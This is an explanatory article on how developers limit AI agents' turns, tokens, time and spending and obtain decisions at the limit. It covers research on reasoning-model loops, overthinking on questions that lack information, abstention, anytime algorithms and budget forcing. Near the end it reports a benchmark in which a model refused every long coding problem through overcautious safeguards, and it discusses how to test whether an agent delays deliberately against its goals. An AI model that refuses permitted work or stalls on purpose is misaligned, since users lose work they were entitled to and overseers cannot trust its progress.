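# Forcing AI agents to decide: time limits, turn limits and agents that do not finish

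## Stopping a process and obtaining a decision

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. Some agents write software or answer customers' questions, while others have to make a ruling, such as whether a claim is valid. An agent may fail to do so because it declines to rule, waits for a document that never comes, deliberates without end or repeats one step indefinitely. Developers therefore set limits, and the surrounding software ends the run after a given number of steps, minutes or dollars. Stopping an agent this way is easy, but getting a useful decision from it is much harder, and a badly chosen limit can add to the difficulty.

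### Models, agents and turns

A language model writes text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It stops when it produces a special end marker or when the software cuts it off. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate thinking before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says this chain can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI hides the thinking from the developer but charges for it.

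Anthropic, in its instructions for building agents on its Claude models, defines a turn as one pass through the agent's loop. The model produces output, and if that output calls a tool (a search, say, or a command), the software runs the tool and feeds the result back. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. In Anthropic's worked example a user wants some failing software tests fixed. Claude runs the tests on turn one and finds three failures, reads the relevant files on turn two, edits the code and sees the tests pass on turn three, and reports success on turn four. A cap of two turns would have ended that run after the reading and before the repair. (People also call a single message in a conversation a turn, and one pass through the loop often produces several messages, so it pays to check which of the two a limit counts.)

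Developers limit turns, tokens, wall-clock time (real elapsed time) and money. No one of these limits can replace the others. A turn limit, for example, does not help if a command hangs in the middle of a turn. *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, therefore gives an example that allows three minutes for each command and fifteen for the whole task. Wall-clock time also includes time the agent spends in a queue or waiting for a person to reply. The same software offers a "working" limit that excludes these waits, but it can undercount so badly that the manual recommends using a wall-clock limit as well. A token limit may apply to a single reply or to the entire run. With Anthropic's software, spending can go slightly over a money limit because the software checks it against the cap only after each reply arrives. These limits are often optional.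 Docker's *Budget* describes caps on money, tokens and working time for agents, all of which are off unless the developer turns them on.

### The refund claim

An agent might handle refund claims for an online shop. A customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent can look up her order, read the shop's policy, write to her and enter a refund. Within ten turns it must approve the claim, reject it or refer it to a person.

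A ten-turn limit is tighter than it sounds. In *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, the retail rules require the agent to identify the customer, then list the details of any consequential action and get an explicit yes before carrying it out. The agent may call only one tool at a time and may not write to the customer in the same turn. Under those rules, approving a refund takes at least five turns, even if the customer's message already contains her email address. The agent must find the account, find the order, propose the refund, enter it once she agrees, and tell her it has been entered. A rejection can take only three turns, because it changes nothing in the shop's records and needs no confirmation. A referral takes four under the rules in *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for spoken conversation, where the agent must call a transfer tool and then tell the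 customer about the transfer.

So a turn limit favors some permitted decisions over others. With a limit of four, the agent cannot approve a claim, whatever its merits. A limit of ten leaves some spare turns, but one request for a photo and one misunderstanding use up many of them. For comparison, *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) allows thirty turns per conversation on a later version of the *τ-bench* test.

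It also matters when the limit stops the conversation. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), another test with simulated customers, instructs them not to treat their own "yes, please do that" as the end of the conversation, because the agent still needs a turn to act on it. If the limit is reached before that turn, a customer who agreed to a refund believes she has one, although the shop has not recorded it.

### What a counter guarantees

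It might seem better to predict which runs will never finish and to stop only those. In general nobody can. The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof: with such an algorithm one could write a program that checks whether any program halts on its own code and then does the opposite, and this program, run on itself, would halt exactly if it did not. (Textbooks credit Alan Turing's paper of 1936. Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor this proof there, but think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the result.)

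The theorem rules out a single method that can tell whether any given program will halt, but many individual programs can still be shown to halt. For example, a loop that adds one to a counter on each pass and quits at ten will stop, provided each pass ends. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. Nothing guarantees in advance that a model will ever produce its end marker, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that runs the model in a loop can still run forever, even if every reply ends, so the loop needs a global counter of its own. Tools also need a timeout, because the counter can't stop the loop if a pass never ends.

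Melo and colleagues want machines that halt because people could then, in principle, check every output against a standard. They state that halting makes this check possible but does not make the outputs right. The check is mostly theoretical, because a system that takes inputs of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible inputs, and a refund claim of only 100 characters, at eight bits each, already gives $2^{800}$. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that restricting systems to finite, halting machines removes one logical obstacle to verification but leaves others, including the amount of computation required.

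In the kettle example, the run ends when the counter reaches ten. This is a forced stop, which means that something outside the agent ends its run whether or not it has reached a decision. A forced answer is a separate operation that makes the agent output one of the permitted decisions when it stops. Ordinary code can guarantee the form of that answer. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that replaces any output that fails a check with a stock output that passes. The shop could similarly record "refer" whenever the agent's last message contains none of the three permitted words, so that it always has a ruling. But Melo and colleagues concede that the stock output may reduce accuracy, and if the shop recorded "reject" for every claim still open at turn ten, those decisions would not be based on any judgment about the claims.

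### What can stand at the limit

Suppose the agent has used its ten turns. It has found the order, asked for a photo and received a blurred one, and in its last note it wrote that the damage probably happened in transit. The result the shop gets now depends on what its developers arranged beforehand.

They could take the best answer so far, here a leaning towards approval. That requires the agent to have kept a usable answer as it worked. Anytime algorithms are designed to do this, but agents often don't. UK AISI's software scores whatever output exists when a run reaches a limit, and according to its manual the score is nearly always "incorrect". This is only limited evidence that agents don't keep usable answers, because many runs that reach a limit would have failed with any amount of time.

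A default outcome takes effect without any judgment by the agent. The shop might pay all claims under £100 when the turns run out, or let them lapse. American law on disputed electronic payments contains a default of this sort. Consumer Compliance Outlook (2025), a Federal Reserve publication, explains that a bank ordinarily has ten business days to investigate a customer's report of an error, and can extend this to 45 calendar days on certain conditions. The main condition, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E*, is that the bank provisionally credits the customer's account. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1693f*, likewise lets a bank put the disputed amount back within ten business days "pending the conclusion of its investigation". With some exceptions, a bank that needs more than ten business days must therefore let the customer hold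 the money while it investigates.

An abstention is an explicit statement that the agent will not decide. "I cannot settle this claim" is honest and tells the customer where she stands, but it leaves the claim open. A handover passes the claim to a person who can close it. Under the rules of *τ-Voice*, the tool call transfers the case, and the message that follows only announces the transfer. An agent that sends the message without making the call has abstained, and the customer is left waiting for someone who has not been told about her claim.

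A stopped run may also return no answer. Anthropic's software ends a run at the turn cap with an error and no final reply. The final reply needs its own turn, so if a developer allows exactly as many turns as there are tool calls, the agent finishes the work but returns no answer. OpenAI warns that a model can reach its token limit while it is still thinking, and the developer then pays for the input and the thinking but receives no visible text. It advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

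A reply that is cut off is worse than an error because it is easier to mistake for a decision. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that when a reply hits its token limit, the developer receives it as a successful response, with a field that records why the model stopped. Software that doesn't check this field could act on "Your refund is approved" when the full sentence would have been "Your refund is approved once we receive the kettle".

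### Different ways of not deciding

Everything so far has treated the missing decision as one condition. It is at least five, and a stop does something different in each.

| What the agent is doing | The kettle claim | What a stop does |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | It has stated that it will not rule on damage it cannot see | Nothing, as the run is already over; a forced answer would override the refusal |
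| Waiting for information | The customer has promised a sharper photo | Closes the claim without the fact that would settle it |
| Deliberating, with progress | It has compared the claim with most of the policy and has one clause left | Throws away the work shortly before it pays off |
| Repeating itself | It has looked up the same order six times | Saves money and loses nothing |
| Disagreeing within a group | A fraud-checking agent and a customer-service agent both hold their ground | Ends the argument; the shop still needs a rule for whose view counts |

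A refusal is the awkward case in this table because it may be the right response. If the photo does not show whether the kettle is cracked, an agent that is forced to approve or reject has to guess, when it had correctly reported that it could not tell. Forcing a decision is useful when the photo is clear and the agent declines anyway.

The unit of a limit also affects which delays it can end. An agent that sits idle until the customer replies uses no turns, so a ten-turn limit will never end the wait. UK AISI's working-time limit would not end it either, since waiting for a person to answer does not count as work. If the customer never replies about her kettle, only a wall-clock limit closes the claim. An agent that repeats a quick lookup can use ten turns in seconds, so a turn limit can stop it long before a one-day deadline would.

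Software can record some of these differences. Anthropic's system gives different stop reasons for a model that declined, one that ran out of tokens, and one that paused after reaching the limit on rounds of tool use on Anthropic's own servers (ten by default). The accompanying advice to developers is to try another model after a refusal, to raise the limit or continue the reply after a truncated one, and to send the unfinished reply back after a pause so that the model can carry on. In *τ^τ-Bench* the simulated customer ends the conversation with one marker if the task is complete, another if the agent has transferred her, and a third if the scenario lacks the information to continue.

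None of these labels distinguishes slow progress from repetition, which is partly caused by the models. An agent that looks up the same order a third time may be stuck in a loop, or it may be sensibly checking whether the warehouse has updated its record. Either way, the run ends with the same message about too many turns. If the developer then raises the limit from ten to twenty, an agent that needed to check one more clause can reach a decision, but a looping agent costs twice as much.

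## Why an agent fails to reach a decision

Whether a higher limit would help depends on why the run has not finished in time. The two causes researchers have studied most closely are repetition and questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Most of their experiments test a reasoning model writing a single reply. Agents that call tools can also loop because of the software around the model, so the rates below do not apply directly to them.

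### Repetition

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 consecutive words or word pieces appeared in it at least 20 times. They chose this strict threshold because nearly all of the extra responses they inspected under a looser one (strings of ten that appeared ten times) were false positives, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. Anyone who writes a loop detector also has to choose how much repetition to require.

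How often a model loops depends on a setting called temperature. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest one. At temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks a token with probability 0.2 one time in five. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and they looped less as the temperature rose. At temperature 0, Pipis and colleagues found these rates for two groups of models:

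| Model | Parameters (a rough measure of size) | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 (student) | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 (student) | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (their teacher) | 32 billion | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models, the students, learned from text that their teacher, QwQ-32B, had written, a method called distillation. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Since the smaller student looped in 30% of responses and the teacher in 4%, Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping.

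Models usually loop more often on harder problems. The smaller student model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, apparently because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about presenting it. They reached that point more often on easy problems. Forcing a model to stop there does little harm because the answer is already in the text, but a student model stuck halfway through a proof hasn't produced an answer yet.

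### How imperfect learning produces a loop

Pipis and colleagues explain one mechanism with a short proof. Suppose a model meets $n$ kinds of situation, all equally common, and each has its own correct next action. One easy action, such as restating a known fact, is available in all of them. The training text takes the easy action with probability $p$ and the correct one with probability $1-p$. Now suppose the model cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities everywhere: $q_0$ for the easy action and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the others. Its average training loss is

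$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i .$$

Training minimizes this loss over probabilities that sum to one. At the minimum, $p/q_0$ and every $(1-p)/(nq_i)$ equal the same constant, which is 1 because the probabilities sum to one. So $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. The model gives the easy action its full probability but splits the correct action's probability evenly between that action and the ones it confuses with it.

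If the easy action has probability $p = 0.3$ and the model cannot distinguish the correct action from four others, each of those five gets $0.7/5 = 0.14$. At temperature 0 the model therefore takes the easy action, and takes it again if it leads back to the same point, even though the text it learned from moved forward 70% of the time. The same happens with three indistinguishable candidates, which get about 0.23 each. With two, each gets 0.35 and the model moves on, though possibly in the wrong direction.

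Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", but the proof assumes only that the learner fits its training data as well as it can. It assumes nothing about the learner's attitude to risk.

In one experiment, a small model was trained from scratch to find its way through a diagram. Five paths leave a hub, only one reaches the goal, and the training walks return to the start with probability 0.3 at each step. At temperature 0, the model reached the goal in 5.48% of its walks, compared with 20% for picking a path at random, because it kept going back to the start. Shorter paths made the correct first step easier to learn, and the looping almost disappeared.

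A higher temperature can break a loop, but the agent can still run out of turns. In the worked example, the model picks the correct action 14% of the time at temperature 1. If every other choice leads back to the same point, it needs about seven attempts on average, while a model that had learned the true probability of 0.7 would need 1.4. There was a similar gap in a version of the experiment where the training walks also explored wrong paths. The model's responses at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

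A second mechanism works even when nothing is hard to learn. Here the training walks tried the five paths at random until one worked. The model learned probabilities close to 0.2 for each path, but its small errors persisted. A path that was slightly favored on one visit to the hub tended to be favored on the next. At temperature 0 the model went down its most-visited path almost 12 times per walk on average, and it reached the goal 44% of the time. Copying its own earlier choice does not fully explain this persistence, because its second-ranked path, which it never took, also stayed the same across 60% of consecutive visits. Because the errors are small, any of the positive temperatures tested brought accuracy to about 99%.

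Something similar happens in real reasoning. On a problem about eight-digit numbers, the smaller OpenThinker3 student made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several more times.

Loops also reinforce themselves, because the model's probability of continuing the repeated text rises towards 1 as that text accumulates. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small model by making one in every thousand training examples a pure loop. The model's probability of returning to the start began near 0.3 and rose towards 1 the longer it looped.

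A stronger model that takes over a stuck run can get stuck too. Pipis and colleagues cut the student's transcript at the first contradiction and had the teacher continue at temperature 0. In all five attempts, the teacher fixed the mistake and reached the right answer. When they cut the same transcript later, after much more repetition, all of the teacher's continuations at temperature 0 looped, though 34 of 50 made progress at temperature 0.7. These results come from one transcript, but they suggest giving the stronger model the original problem or an early part of the transcript instead of everything the stuck model wrote.

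### Circling before the words repeat

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops. Some require long exact arithmetic, such as square roots to many decimal places. Others are logical paradoxes or puzzles with many dependent steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Every kind of model produced numerical loops, in which digits cycle. Statement loops, in which whole sentences recur, were mostly confined to reasoning models. An ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had them on 0.6% of tasks, compared with 36% for a distilled reasoning model of the same size.

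These rates are much higher than everyday use would produce. The distilled 32-billion model looped on half of LoopBench but on under 7% of AIME problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial models from 2025, looped on about 5% of LoopBench with thinking turned on and on none of the AIME problems.

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size or distillation. This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Pipis and colleagues, who describe mostly loops of restated sentences, because Duan and colleagues' results also show fewer statement loops in larger models. In the distilled Qwen models, statement loops fall from 45% to 37% to 36% as size goes from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 family, they fall from 10% to 5% to 4% over a similar range, while numerical loops rise from 19% to 26%. Size can't fully explain looping, though,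 since one distilled model with 8 billion parameters looped less than any of the 32-billion reasoning models.

A statement loop starts before the text repeats, so a detector that only compares strings will flag it late. Duan and colleagues recorded the model's internal state at each sentence and sorted the states into 200 groups by similarity. The sequence of groups was already cycling before any sentence recurred word for word, because the model was writing new sentences about the same few ideas. Words such as "But" and "Wait" appeared unusually often at this stage. Once the wording does repeat, the model's attention (the weight it gives to earlier text when it picks the next token) falls heavily on the latest repetitions, which makes another one more likely.

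Duan and colleagues tried to detect these loops earlier by monitoring the model's internal states and raising an alarm when signs of looping accumulated. Across eight models, the method detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text repeated, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised an alarm on 24% to 34% of the runs that never looped.

That false alarm rate is a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where about half the runs looped. If 50 runs in 1,000 loop, an alarm with the rates measured for one of the models (74% detection and 28% false alarms) would catch 37 loops and interrupt 266 healthy runs. The alarm makes more sense as a trigger for a closer look than as a reason to end the run. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which customers of commercial models do not normally have.

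Newer open models still have trouble finishing. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, found that with thinking turned on, two Qwen3.5 models lost up to 99% of their runs to truncation and repetition loops. That figure combines the two, so some of those runs may have been making progress when the limit cut them off.

### Questions with something missing

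A model can also go on too long because the question has no answer as it stands. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li et al., 2025) defines the problem formally. Let $\mathcal{F}(P,Q)$ be the set of answers to question $Q$ that follow from the premises $P$. A sound question has exactly one answer, $|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1$. If removing a premise leaves a set $P'$ for which $|\mathcal{F}(P',Q)| \neq 1$, that premise was essential. The simplest example is "What is the value of a?" with no further information. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens about it and answered 2.

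Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models typically write two to four times as much when a problem lacks information needed to solve it. On 582 school arithmetic problems with one number removed, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,246 tokens on average, against 1,226 for the intact versions. It abstained in 16.5% of cases, either pointing out the gap and declining to answer or asking for the missing number. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote about 200 tokens on both versions and abstained in 47% of cases. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, also wrote more than twice as much on the incomplete problems, but it abstained in 56% of cases, more than any other model on that set, so training for reasoning does not necessarily remove the ability to decline.

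The responses were long even though the models usually detected the problem early. Fan and colleagues split the reasoning of four open models into steps and had GPT-4o judge whether each step expressed doubt that the question could be solved. Between 83% and 100% of responses expressed such doubt, on average within the first four steps. On the arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-R1 first expressed doubt around step two, but its responses ran to about 54 steps. After first expressing doubt, the models reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant and questioned their own reasoning.

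Fan and colleagues say that the models do not "dare" to abstain. They suggest that training rewards correct final answers and does too little to discourage long responses, and that other models then pick up the habit through distillation. To test the distillation claim, they trained a small ordinary model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas. The model began to write longer responses and abstain less. This shows that the habit spreads easily, but not how DeepSeek-R1 acquired it.

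*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a model as noticing a problem only if its reasoning explicitly recognized that information was missing or ambiguous. Two open models did this in 45% and 53% of cases, but abstained in only 19% and 21%. Even when they recognized the problem, they still answered about six times in ten.

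The second of these failures is fairly easy to fix. Prompting the two models to check first whether they had all the information raised abstention to 53% and 66%. Gu and colleagues then trained the models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. Abstention rose to 89% and 72%, and responses to the incomplete questions shrank from over 2,600 tokens to about 350. When the trained models detected missing information, they abstained more than 99% of the time. However, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 92% to 87% for one model and from 97.5% to 93% for the other.

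A later paper, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller difference in length. Its models averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions, about 20% more than the 1,055 on answerable ones. But the test covered only four small models, and the prompt warned them that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they saw that it was. Even so, they reasoned for longer than necessary, since they needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. A comparison group of 83 people showed no clear difference in the time they spent on the two kinds of question.

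Larger commercial models also abstain inconsistently. In one part of *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that includes ill-posed questions about images, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 8% of the questions it should have declined, and in another part it abstained on 66%.

### When declining or waiting is right

An agent should decline to decide when it lacks a fact that would settle the matter and has no way to get it. Its refusal is more useful if it identifies that fact. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem that refers to a variable $y$ without defining it. One response declines and asks for something inessential, and another asks what $y$ is. Only the second tells the user what to supply. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also prefers a request for the missing fact, or a conditional answer, to a bare refusal. In the refund case from the previous section, the agent could write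 that the shop owes the customer £60 if the kettle was cracked on delivery. A person who takes over the claim then only has to find out whether it was.

"I don't know" can also mean that the question is too hard for the model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) separates this from questions that nobody could answer as posed, and notes that its own trained model abstains on both. A stronger model or more time may solve a hard problem, but neither will supply missing information, such as a photo the customer never sent.

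Waiting makes sense when the missing fact may still arrive and could change the decision. Suppose each extra day costs the shop £2 in handling and goodwill. The chance that the customer's photo arrives tomorrow is one in two, and a photo would prevent a wrong £60 decision one time in ten. Waiting another day is then worth $0.5 \times 0.1 \times £60 = £3$, more than it costs. After a week of silence, the chance of a photo tomorrow may be only one in ten. Another day is then worth 60 pence, less than the £2 it costs, so an agent that keeps waiting as before is now making a mistake.

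### Telling these apart from stalling

Stalling means continuing to act or talk, intentionally or not, without getting closer to a decision. A long run is weak evidence of stalling, because hard problems take longer and also produce more errors. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than correct ones.

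A better test is to change the supposed cause of the indecision. If an agent declines because a fact is missing, it should decide once someone supplies the fact. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) ran this test in reverse on eight recent models, using multiple-choice science questions that allowed them to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%, the highest being that of OpenAI's Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised the rates by at most 11 percentage points. Most of Astra's abstentions did not depend on whether the right answer was available, so a developer could not use them to find the questions that lacked one. Its 63% rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a model may reasonably abstain on a question it finds too hard.

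If an agent says it is waiting, the record should show that it sent a request and that a reply could still come. An agent waiting for a photo it never asked for is stalling from the start. If an agent is deliberating, a developer can compare its notes at two points to see whether it has settled any open question in between.

Sometimes the record does not show why an agent gave no answer. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think produced no answer on 14, 17 and 19 of 100 hard questions in three rounds, and it is impossible to tell from the counts alone whether it ran out of budget, declined or failed for a technical reason. In *Relay-Bench* (2026), only 50 of 90 responses from three leading models contained a readable final answer, but some of the causes were recorded. Among the longest problems, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped on every one written in code, and the software marked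 those stops as refusals. *Relay-Bench* attributes them to overcautious safeguards.

It also suggests that Claude, which gave only one wrong answer, has a stronger "internal incentive" than the others to avoid making things up. The low error count doesn't establish this, because a safeguard that cuts off replies also prevents wrong answers, whatever the model's incentives are. Delay isn't reliable evidence of a motive either, since a small model trained only to walk through a diagram can go in circles until its budget runs out. To show that an agent delays deliberately, an experiment would need to keep the difficulty and available information the same, change only the consequences of deciding, and find that the agent takes longer when a quick decision would work against its goals.

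## Cutting off reasoning and taking the answer so far

When a limit ends a run, the developer can still ask for an answer based on the work so far. The quality of that answer depends on how the agent's answers improve with time. Computer scientists developed a theory of this in the 1980s for robots and planning programs, and researchers have recently tested how well reasoning models fit it.

### Anytime algorithms

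Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot has to classify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyzes the image, the more likely it is to be right. But the objects arrive at irregular intervals and the belt may speed up, so some decisions get much less time than others, and a program that always needs two seconds will have no answer when it only has one.

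Dean and Boddy proposed and named anytime algorithms, which can pause and resume with almost no overhead, return an answer whenever they are stopped, and give answers that improve in a well-behaved way as they run. Newton's method for square roots is a simple example. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, so stopping after the second step gives a slightly less accurate answer than waiting for the third.

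A performance profile describes this improvement. It is a function $Q(t)$ that gives the quality of the answer after running time $t$. With diminishing returns, the curve rises quickly at first and then flattens. A procedure that produces nothing until it finishes has a step instead:

$$Q(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < \tau \\ c & \text{if } t \geq \tau \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time the procedure needs and $c$ is the value of its finished answer. If the deadline falls before $\tau$, the robot has to carry out a default reaction. Dean and Boddy think step-shaped procedures work well if the available time hardly varies, because the programmer can then design the procedure to fit that time. They consider such situations rare.

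The profile also determines how an agent should divide its time among several decisions. Suppose the refund agent has three minutes left for two claims, one for the kettle and one for a coat. The first, second and third minutes spent on the kettle would raise the chance of a correct ruling by 20, 10 and 5 percentage points, and those spent on the coat would raise it by 12, 8 and 4. The agent should spend each minute where it adds most, so the kettle gets two minutes and the coat gets one, for a total gain of 42 points. Dean and Boddy give an algorithm that allocates small slices of time this way.

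Looking only one minute ahead works here because each extra minute on a claim gains less than the one before. If the coat claim gained nothing in the first minute and 30 points in the second, an agent following the same rule would never start it. The agent would gain 35 points from the kettle, although one minute on the kettle and two on the coat would have gained 50.

### When the running time has to be known in advance

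Some procedures give a good answer for any deadline, but only if they know the deadline when they start. A game-playing program might choose how many moves ahead to search so that it finishes in exactly one minute. If someone interrupts it after 50 seconds, it may have nothing to return. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, call such a procedure a contract algorithm, as opposed to an interruptible one. Contract algorithms are often easier to design than interruptible ones but are useful in fewer situations.

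A programmer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer contracts and returning the result of the longest finished run. Bernstein and colleagues credit Russell and Zilberstein's *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991) with suggesting that the length double each time (1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on). The worst time to interrupt is just before a run ends, because the program has used the time but does not yet have the result.

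| Length of the current run | Time when it would finish | Longest run finished before that | Its share of the elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 26% |

An interruption just before time 15, for example, comes after the program has spent nearly 8 units on the run it is about to lose and 3 units on the two shortest runs, whose answers it no longer needs. Only the run of length 4 counts. In general, the run of length $2^k$ would end at time $2^{k+1}-1$, and the longest finished run has length $2^{k-1}$. The share is therefore

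$$\frac{2^{k-1}}{2^{k+1}-1},$$

which is always slightly more than a quarter and approaches a quarter as $k$ grows.

Growth rates other than doubling do worse. If each run is $c$ times as long as the one before, then just before the run of length $c^k$ finishes, about $c^{k+1}/(c-1)$ of time has elapsed, but the longest finished run has length $c^{k-1}$. The ratio of elapsed time to useful time approaches $c^2/(c-1)$, which is 4 for $c=2$ and 4.5 for both $c=1.5$ and $c=3$. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no schedule on a single processor can guarantee a ratio below 4. On $m$ processors the best ratio is $(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}/m$, or about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four.

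These guarantees assume that the program has no information about when it will be interrupted. In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, Zilberstein et al. also derive the best sequence for a program that knows how likely each deadline is.

The guarantees also assume that every run starts from scratch. Software that runs a reasoning model can avoid the waste of restarting, because the model's thinking so far is text. The software can save that text, ask for an answer, and resume from the saved text if there is still time. The only wasted tokens are those spent on the provisional answer. This helps only if the unfinished thinking contains enough for a usable answer.

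### Budget forcing

The usual way to get an answer from unfinished thinking is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced in January 2025. The software does the following:

1. It counts the tokens the model writes while thinking.
2. If the model ends its thinking before the limit, the software does nothing.
3. At the limit, it adds the marker that normally ends the model's thinking.
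4. It can also add the words "Final Answer:".
5. The model continues from there, and writes an answer.

This works because a language model picks each token based on the text before it, and that text doesn't show who wrote the marker. An answer always followed the marker in the model's training data, so an answer is now the most likely continuation.

The same trick can make the model think longer. When the model tries to end its thinking, the software leaves out the marker and adds "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, recounted and found three.

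Muennighoff and colleagues tested the method on s1-32B, which they made by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples. Suppressing the marker to make the model continue raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two more correct answers out of 30. The score stopped rising after six extensions, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into a repetitive loop. They tested at temperature 0, where Pipis and colleagues later found that models loop most, so random sampling might allow more extensions before the model starts to loop.

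They also checked how often each method kept the model within its limits. Budget forcing did so every time, but they counted only thinking tokens, and a model can keep reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker.

### What happens at different cut points

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested whether reasoning models behave like anytime algorithms. Their main results cover the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They repeated the tests on larger and smaller models and on two other families, DeepSeek-R1's distilled Llama models and Nemotron-3-Nano. The tasks were 500 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 500 competition problems from MATH-500, the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, and recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS takes more than six minutes on average per programming problem, so a user might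 well want to interrupt it.

For each problem, they first let the model finish and measured the length of its thinking. They then cut that same thinking at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and had the model continue from the cut. They recorded two quantities. The accuracy after a cut at point $X$ is

$$A(X) = \Pr[a' = a^* \mid X],$$

where $a'$ is the model's answer after the cut and $a^*$ is the correct one. $L(X)$ is the number of tokens the model writes after the cut, including any further thinking as well as the answer. For an anytime algorithm $A(X)$ should never fall as $X$ rises, and for a user in a hurry $L(X)$ should be small.

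A hard interrupt ends the model's thinking at the cutoff. Wu and colleagues used two versions. One only closes the thinking, so the model can still write a few lines of working before its answer. The other also starts the answer in the required format, such as by opening a box for a number or a code block for a program, which is meant to leave room only for the answer.

With hard interrupts, later cuts mostly gave higher accuracy, as the theory requires. The main exception was Magistral, which did slightly better on the programming problems when it was cut off late than when it was allowed to finish.

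These curves are averages over many problems, and each answer is either right or wrong. A curve can therefore be smooth even if individual answers change abruptly from wrong to right, each at a different time. If a developer cuts off an agent's reasoning on a refund claim at half the usual time, she still gets a complete ruling, but it is less likely to be correct, and she has no indication of whether this claim needed the remaining time.

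A limit of 30% is also impossible to set in practice, because nobody knows the full length until the model has finished. Wu and colleagues therefore regrouped the AIME results by absolute length, and compared only problems that took similar amounts of thinking when uninterrupted. For the three main models, hard interrupts had almost no effect on the problems that needed the least thinking. They also made little difference on the problems that needed the most, because the models usually failed those even without an interruption. Accuracy fell most on the problems in between. If refund claims follow the same pattern, a tight limit will cause few extra errors on claims that are obvious or that the agent would probably get wrong anyway. The extra errors will mainly be on claims the agent could have settled with more time.

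Cutting off Qwen3-8B's reasoning in the middle of a word rather than at the end of a paragraph made no significant difference to its performance on the mathematics problems. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters performed similarly under hard interrupts, except on the AIME, where the larger ones did better.

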